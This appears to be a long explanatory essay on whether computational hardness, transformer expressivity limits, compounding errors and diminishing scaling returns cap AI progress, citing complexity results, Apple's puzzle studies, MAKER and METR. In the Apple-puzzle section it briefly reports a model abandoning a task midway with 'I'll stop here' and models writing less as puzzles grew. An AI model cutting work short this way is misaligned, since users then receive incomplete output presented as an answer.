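The essayist Gwern replies to Naam and others in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Gwern argues against Naam's figure that an AI could copy itself with little effort, producing a successor 100 percent as intelligent. Naam's model also holds computing power fixed. If each gain in intelligence takes more computing power than the last, an AI can keep improving as long as it has access to more and more computers.

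Gwern counters the general argument by pointing out that people rarely need a perfect answer. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had computed a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. A delivery company would hardly notice the difference. Researchers had also solved a problem with 85,900 cities exactly.

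People can often change the problem, too. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owners put barcodes on the floor. This reply also limits what Adams can conclude from cryptography. His argument is strongest there, because cryptographers look for problems that are hard for typical keys, not just for a few. But a spy who cannot break a cipher can steal the key, exploit a bug in the software or tamper with the computer before it is delivered. Gwern cites the documents Edward Snowden leaked as evidence of how often America's National Security Agency did such things.

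Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, meaning differences in speed that do not depend on the size of the problem. One agent can work a million times faster than another even if the difficulty grows at the same rate for both. If computing time doubles with every added item, the faster agent can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, and Adams's argument holds up well. If computing time grows with the square of the problem's size, the faster agent can handle a problem a thousand times larger.

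Gwern's last reply is that small advantages can bring large rewards. Judging by their ratings, the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo should score about 94 percent against world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, that gives Komodo a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Neither player comes close to perfect chess, which is an extremely hard problem on boards of unlimited size, but Komodo only needs to play better than Carlsen. Similarly, in business, a slightly better investor or shipping company can take most of the profit.

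These replies show that the difficulty of some problems does not imply that no AI can far surpass people. They do not show how far ahead of people AI will get, and Gwern says that setting a limit would require a much more detailed analysis linking computing power to performance on particular tasks.

### When hardness assumptions fall

Most claims of hardness rest on unproved assumptions, and Gwern notes that some of these could turn out to be false. One such assumption concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Simple methods take roughly n² steps, and many results in computer science have relied on the assumption that no method can lower the exponent. Researchers have made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every pair of points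 in a network.

Even a tiny reduction in the exponent refutes an assumption of this kind and removes the support from every theorem that relied on it, but it has almost no practical effect. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the faster method has no extra overhead. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the faster method to halve the number of steps.

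A similar argument from hardness concerns automating mathematics. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* defends the view that settling open mathematical questions is inherently difficult. That may be true, but human mathematicians face this difficulty too.

3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths are both in P, so faster methods for them do not settle P versus NP. That question remains open, and the assumption behind the Ingenia theorem has not been refuted. Much of the practical benefit of P = NP may not depend on the answer. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, argued that AI and other advances in computing were already delivering most of the benefits that a proof of P = NP would promise.

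## What a transformer can compute

Researchers can prove far more about transformers than about human intelligence, because a transformer has an exact mathematical description. The main results are about how much sequential computation a transformer can do before it produces a token.

### One pass through the layers

Suppose someone shuffles five cups by following a list of *n* instructions, each a permutation (a rearrangement) such as "swap the first and third cups". A person can work out where the cups end up by following the instructions one at a time, which takes *n* steps. A team working in parallel could be faster by combining each pair of instructions into a single rearrangement, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer's number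 of layers stays the same. Each layer can process the whole list at once, but it can use only the results of the layer below.

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation using circuits. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates in which the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, and the depth (the longest path from input to output) stays the same for inputs of any length. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ includes nontrivial problems such as multiplying large numbers and sorting lists.

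*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. These proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and stack the circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. They assume the network stores numbers with limited precision, as real computers do.

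Most complexity theorists believe the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ differs from P.

If the belief is right, the cup problem is hard for typical lists as well as for the worst ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version that allows only 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements, so a blind guess is right one time in 60. Networks that wrote down a running result after each instruction solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. Erasing these results before the final answer reduced accuracy to chance. Networks that had to answer immediately handled short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which they failed.

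### Writing the steps down

Written steps help because the text is all that a transformer carries from one pass to the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the text as the system's state. Developers store some intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute them from the text. A network that writes down the order of the cups after each instruction has to apply only one instruction per pass, which takes only a few layers.

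*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their result is:

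TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)² + n²)

TIME(r(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about r(n) steps when the input has length *n*. CoT(r(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve with about r(n) written steps. The left half means that a transformer needs no more written steps than the machine needs steps. The right half limits how much more the transformer can do. This limit contains a square because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, which take a Turing machine many steps to look up.

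To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate the machine by writing a token for each of the machine's steps:

1. The token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which its head moves.
2. To find the head's current position, the network adds up all the moves so far.
3. It then uses attention to find the last time the head was in that position, and reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

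The power of a transformer therefore depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, such as tracking the cups |
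| About *n*² | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The constructions use idealised attention and a slightly modified network. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably intractable in practice.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) shows that much smaller increases in the number of steps also add power. It proves that CoT(r(n)) is strictly smaller than CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)) for every ε above zero, provided that r(n) is at least *n* and grows regularly. For example, some problem is solvable with about n^1.01 written steps but not with any fixed multiple of *n*. The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which states that Turing machines can solve more problems given sufficiently more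 time. Applied directly, that theorem separates r(n) steps only from about r(n)⁹. The paper narrows this gap by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. The result does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

Developers could also lift the one-pass limit without written steps, by feeding the network's internal numbers back through its layers in a loop. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that the number of written steps needed grows with the total number of operations in a computation, while the number of loops grows only with the longest sequence of operations that must be done in order. The cup problem takes only about log *n* loops with the pairing method.

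### Possible weights and trained weights

If a proof shows that a certain kind of transformer cannot solve a problem in one pass, no method of training will change that. But a proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable weights (the adjustable strengths of a network's connections) exist, and training may never find them.

Subset parity shows how wide the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it can learn. A small transformer could count the ones at a fixed set of positions in its input and report whether the total is odd. But if the positions are secret, gradient descent has almost no chance of learning the task in polynomial time.

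The ability to express a computation is also not rare. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines how simple a next-token predictor can be while still carrying out general computation step by step. It cites an argument by Eran Malach that much of the power of autoregressive models comes from writing out intermediate steps rather than from the architecture. If so, theorems about what transformers can express do little to explain why they succeed where other designs have not.

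The evidence from training is mixed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an early experiment in which writing out intermediate steps raised a model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8 to 20.1 percent, although suitable weights could in principle have done this without error. According to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers can lead a transformer to reason in steps, but only with the right training data. Recent models certainly use their steps. When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

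### The argument of *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, try to derive a limit on LLMs and agents from the amount of computation they perform:

1. Given a prompt of N tokens, a transformer performs about N²·d operations, where *d* is the number of values that represent each token. The total depends on the prompt's length and not on its difficulty.
2. By the time-hierarchy theorem, some tasks require more operations than this.
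3. A system that performs too few operations cannot carry out a task correctly, though it may guess the answer.
4. So an LLM, or an agent based on one, will unavoidably hallucinate on such tasks. Nor can it reliably check another agent's work on them.

The first step describes a single pass, which produces one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes, so its total work depends on how much it writes. In a forum thread about *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares the argument to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. The limit may be real, but it does not cover agents.

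The paper's first example is listing every string of *k* tokens. With two tokens to choose from, there are 2^k strings. For *k* = 10, that is 1,024 strings, or 10,240 tokens, and a model that writes them all out makes one pass per token. For *k* = 100, the list would be too long for any person or computer to write. Sikka and Sikka treat finding how many such strings exist as equally hard, but the answer is 2^k, which takes one short calculation.

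Their second example, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, doesn't show a limit even on a single pass. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, which takes at least 2n² tokens, so by their own formula one pass performs at least 4n⁴·d operations, more than the task needs. Counting operations therefore gives no reason to think a transformer can't multiply large matrices in one pass, though it doesn't show that one can. There are also faster methods than the schoolbook one. Computational Complexity reports a lower bound of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

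The paper's measurement also fits poorly with its emphasis on N². A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every prompt of 17 tokens. A standard rule of thumb is two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per token for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights, which gives 2 × 3.2 billion × 17, or about 109 billion. With *d* = 3,072, the term N²·d is less than a million operations in each of the model's 28 layers, a tiny part of the total. At this length, the number of operations is almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens. Each additional token the model writes adds at least 6.4 billion operations.

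Sikka and Sikka do not believe that reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering, escape the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later. They argue that each pass is as limited as before, and that a single step of reasoning may require more computation than one pass can do. But a model can divide such a step into smaller ones, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that steps as small as a Turing machine's are enough. Sikka and Sikka also argue that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks, citing Apple's experiments with puzzles. This objection is sound wherever it applies, but developers can raise the budget.

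They also concede that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities", which undermines their conclusion about agents. An agent calls its model repeatedly, and ten calls to one model can do the same work as one call to each of ten identical copies.

### Can agents check one another's work?

Sikka and Sikka illustrate the claim about checking with the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They say that an agent that can't use precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations has to compare a route through 20 cities with every other route to verify that it is the shortest. There are 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, which they round to 10¹⁷. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about two years.

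In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method for the travelling salesman problem that takes about n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which take under half a second at a billion steps per second. For each group of cities and each possible last city, the method finds the shortest route that starts from home and visits the whole group. It starts with groups of one city and builds the results for larger groups from those for smaller ones. If two partial routes cover the same cities and end in the same place, it drops the longer one and never examines the routes that would have continued from it. The method uses no heuristics or approximations, so ruling them out does not make it necessary to compare all the routes.

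The number of steps in Held and Karp's method still grows exponentially, and proving that a route is the shortest is hard in the worst case. But Sikka and Sikka generalise to the claim that checking an answer takes at least as long as producing it. The problem of loading two vans equally counts against this, because simple addition can check an answer. Their matrix example is also a counterexample. To test whether A × B = C, a program can pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. This takes about n² operations. A wrong C passes each test at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million.

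Agents can also leave the checking to other software. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had verified it. Computational Complexity called the result the most important of the year in its field "for now".

### The cost of long serial work

A model that carried out Held and Karp's method for 20 cities entirely in text, at one token per step, would have to write about 400 million tokens. That is 400 times as much text as a model with a context window of a million tokens can take into account at once. At 100 tokens per second, writing it would take 46 days.

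A sensible agent would write a short program instead and run it. According to *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a program that repeats an operation N times takes a few dozen tokens whatever N is, while writing out the repetitions takes tokens in proportion to N. In the experiments of *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), running the code took less than a second. When the researchers turned off code execution, models that had relied on it did no better than chance at the next step, even though they could still see their earlier work.

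Programs help only where the model can specify the procedure in advance. In tasks such as research or negotiation, each decision may depend on the result of the last one and require the model's own judgement, so the model has to work through them in sequence. Some of this sequential work is unavoidable. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites proofs that, under one idealised form of attention, the number of written steps needed to multiply numbers or find a median grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. More chips can run more chains in parallel, but they speed up a single chain much less, because each token has to wait for the one before. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes almost three hours. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) adds that a written step may be wrong and that later steps may ignore it, so mistakes also have more chances to accumulate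 in a longer chain.

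## Do errors compound in long tasks?

If a model can make a mistake at every token, a long enough answer seems bound to contain one. LeCun expresses this idea as a formula, which he uses to argue that autoregressive generation is doomed.

### The formula and its assumptions

Let *e* be the probability that a new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors at different tokens are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

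P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Yann LeCun argues that the probability of a language model's answer being correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. According to PPC Land, he wrote in his slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)." The redesign he wants is a system built around world models.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates the half-life, the length at which the chance of a correct answer falls to one half. It is roughly 0.69 divided by *e*, the error rate per token. At an error rate of 1 percent, the half-life is about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph, and at 0.1 percent it is about 700. For an even chance of getting a million tokens right, the error rate would have to be below 7 in 10 million.

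Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes that errors are equally likely at every position, that they are independent of one another, and that the model can never recover from them.

LeCun's argument depends little on errors being independent. If errors are permanent, the chance of a correct answer is the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)…, where each *e* is the probability of an error at that token if there have been none before it. As long as these probabilities stay above some fixed minimum, the product shrinks exponentially even if they depend on one another. To reject LeCun's conclusion, a critic has to show that the error rate falls as the text gets longer, or that models can repair their errors.

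### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk. In the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", a model needs to know something to get the year right, while grammar nearly settles the word "in". They call the risky tokens key tokens and give them their own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

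Here *k* is the number of key tokens, and e_non is the error rate of the other tokens, which they expect to approach zero as the context grows. If *k* stops growing once the main facts are in the text, extra length adds almost no risk of error. If *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, the chance of success falls as a power of *n*, much more slowly than exponential decay.

The evidence that Arbuzov and colleagues cite does not establish either pattern. One study found that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If key tokens make up a constant 9 percent, the decay is still exponential, only 11 times slower. With a 1 percent error rate on key tokens and none on the rest, the half-life rises from 70 tokens to about 770. Their argument holds only if *k*, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis. They say that nobody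 has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The hypothesis is plausible for an essay that defends a single thesis, but less so for a large program in which every module brings new decisions.

### Repairing errors

A language model can write a wrong result in its chain of thought and correct it a few lines later. Miranda suggests a two-state model of this, in which a system is either on track or off track and has some probability of returning to the track at each step. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance per step of going off track and, once off, a 10 percent chance per step of getting back. Its chance of being on track levels off at 10/11, or about 91 percent, however many steps it takes. The two-state model suits tasks where only the end result matters, such as debugging a program until it works, but not tasks where each step counts, such as making payments,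 because money sent to the wrong account may not be recovered.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested how well three older models correct their own errors without outside help. Li gave each model 500 school mathematics problems, collected its wrong answers, and asked it to check them. GPT-3.5 corrected 27 percent of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29 percent. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, corrected only 17 percent, though it had made just 30 errors, too few for a firm comparison. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which a second look is less likely to fix. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10 percent of its wrong answers as wrong. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, the two weaker models corrected more than 60 percent of their errors, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected only 20 percent. Since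 Li tested only wrong answers, the results do not show how often a model would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

These figures support LeCun where a model has nothing but its own judgement to go on. An external check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, changes the calculation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that checks each step and tries again when the check rejects the result. They prove that

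P(all N steps correct) ≥ [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

where *R* is the number of attempts allowed per step, ρ is the highest probability that the check rejects an attempt, and α is the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. Take their example of 100 steps, where the check rejects half of all attempts. If every rejected attempt really was wrong, a system without the check would almost never finish correctly. With 12 attempts per step and an α of 0.02 percent, the chance of a flawless run is over 95 percent, and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

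The formula is still exponential in the number of steps. More attempts can make ρᴿ arbitrarily small, but they don't reduce α, the error rate of the check. If 1 percent of accepted results are wrong, the guaranteed chance of getting 100 steps right is at most 37 percent. Long proofs are a favourable case because a proof checker such as Lean has an α close to zero, but nobody has a check that reliable for a business plan.

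### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that models break down on long tasks comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. The researchers chose puzzles because they could adjust the size without changing the rules and check every move with a simulator.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

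Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote less before answering, although it had plenty of its token allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

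Shojaee and colleagues' results do not fit LeCun's formula well. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi should come after about the same number of moves on average, however many disks there are. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and failed before the 50th with 12. It also solved the 31-move version almost every time, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. The researchers think that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare in the training data.

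*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the tests. Writing a move takes about 10 tokens, so the 64,000-token limit is too small for more than 12 or 13 disks. In one replication, a model stopped listing moves and wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but Apple had marked models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. However, he ran only a few trials, and he conceded that the collapse came well before the token limit. He attributed this to models cutting their answers short.

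In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but defended the rest. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. This is a good answer to Lawsen, because a model that stops to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list rather than make a wrong move. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and it collapsed slightly sooner. On the use of programs, they replied that the standard solution is probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks for an integral by hand isn't testing what software can do. That is fair if the question is how a model reasons unaided, but it matters less for claims about agents, which can run programs.

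Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results partly supported each side. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Apple had used for three pairs.

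Solving the 100-pair puzzle is less impressive than it sounds, because the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. When the boat holds four, one pair can ferry all the others across, which takes 197 trips but hardly any planning. Gemini had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

### Noise instead of failed reasoning

Researchers were debating what such failures mean before Apple's paper. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and on problems such as choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are adjacent. They suggested that transformers cannot compute functions made up of many simpler ones. That explanation has weakened, because writing out intermediate steps provably lets a transformer overcome the limit on what it can compute in a single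 pass.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another. They propose that the attention mechanism gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, that these small errors add up over a long context, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, the amount of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2 it simplifies to

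accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 63 percent at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | About 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01% |

Accumulating noise gives near-perfect accuracy on short tasks and then a steep drop, which looks like a collapse of reasoning. Over very long tasks, accuracy falls only as a power of the length, in general c^(−q). (The paper's text gives twice that exponent, which does not follow from its formula.)

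Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In the Tower of Hanoi task, they shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions and gave the models an explicit rule for each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve their formula predicted. The constant-error formula fitted the data poorly. Their formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model switches between methods. It did fit once they prescribed a method.

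A good fit does not prove that noisy attention is the cause, since the formula rests on several simplifying assumptions and has two numbers to adjust for each model and task. But the explanation led to a remedy that worked. Raju and Netrapalli had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. If the model had been unable to represent multiplication, changing the notation would not have helped.

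### A million steps without an error

If long contexts cause the errors, giving the model a fresh, short context at every step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model must give the next move and the resulting position. MAKER makes several calls for each step. It discards responses that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong, and counts each remaining response as a vote. Voting continues until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. MAKER then passes the winning position to the next step.

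Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The formulas for one step and for all *s* steps are

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

P(all correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. A lead of one vote means accepting the first answer, and the chance of a flawless run is then about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. A lead of three gives an error in about one step in 970,000, and a 34 percent chance of getting through all the moves. With a lead of four, the error rate is one in 96 million:

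(1 + (1/99)⁴)⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ ≈ 0.989

This gives about a 99 percent chance of a flawless run with little more than four votes per step. The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a trained chain of thought. Its error rate was around one in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough.

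MAKER refutes the claim that errors must pile up whenever an autoregressive model takes part in a long task. LeCun could answer that wrapping a voting system around a model counts as a redesign, but then the redesign is ordinary software, and the model inside it is still an LLM.

The experiment did not test whether a model can decide what to do. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they say they were testing execution, not insight. Votes were also easy to count because each step has one right answer in a fixed format, whereas two good paragraphs of an essay rarely match word for word. And voting only works if the right answer is the most common one. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. Even in this uniform puzzle, a few steps were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds. Meyerson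 and colleagues report promising early results on long multiplication with a version that divides up the problem by itself, but they leave open which important tasks can be divided this way.

### How long a task can agents complete?

METR tests each AI agent on over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. A typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so errors have many chances to compound. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task.

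The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a constant failure rate could explain METR's data. In his model, each minute that a task would take a human carries the same risk that the agent fails, and the 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It implies that the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

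One of METR's own observations is evidence against a literally constant failure rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results over METR's usual six runs. Much of what looks like a steady risk of failure comes from the agent being able to do some tasks and not others.

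Even if Ord is right, the failure rate is not fixed across models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. All these models are autoregressive, yet the horizon has grown by a factor of 1,440, so on Ord's reading the risk per minute has fallen by the same factor. To derive a ceiling from the formula, a sceptic would need a separate reason why *e* cannot keep falling.

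The most recent time horizon estimates are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which solved so many of the tasks that METR could hardly set an upper limit on its ability. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that took eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure.

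Success on METR's tasks may also overstate what agents can do in a job. The tasks are self-contained and software can score them, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that agents complete there are much shorter than the extrapolations predict. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Compounding errors may be part of the reason, since messy work seldom comes with a reliable check at each step. But agents in a real job also have to work out what people want and deal with goals that change along the way, and they can fail at that within minutes, before many errors could compound.

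## Diminishing returns to scale

AI agents complete longer tasks than they did in 2023 partly because developers have used more computing power to train better models. Many sceptics expect this source of progress to run out because each further gain requires more computing power than the last. A formula that developers themselves use to plan training runs supports this premise.

### The scaling law

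Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how a developer with a fixed computing budget should divide it between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and recorded the loss of each one. For a single token, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss of a model is the average over many tokens. They fitted this formula:

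L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from its limited training. Together they make up the reducible error. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

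Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. A developer with ten times the computing power does best, by this formula, to make the model about 2.83 times as large and train it on about 3.53 times as many tokens. Both reducible terms then shrink by the same factor:

2.83^(−0.34) ≈ 3.53^(−0.28) ≈ 0.70

The reducible error falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.154), where C is the computing power. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30 percent. Halving the error takes about 90 times as much computing power, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3 million times as much.

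Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants were inaccurate. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The old constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions. The new constants give about 20. With the new values, which include E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 34 percent, and halving that error takes about 50 times the computing power.

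The correction slightly improves the outlook, but the returns still diminish. For a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the new formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the computing power would lower the total loss to 1.92.

### What follows from a power law

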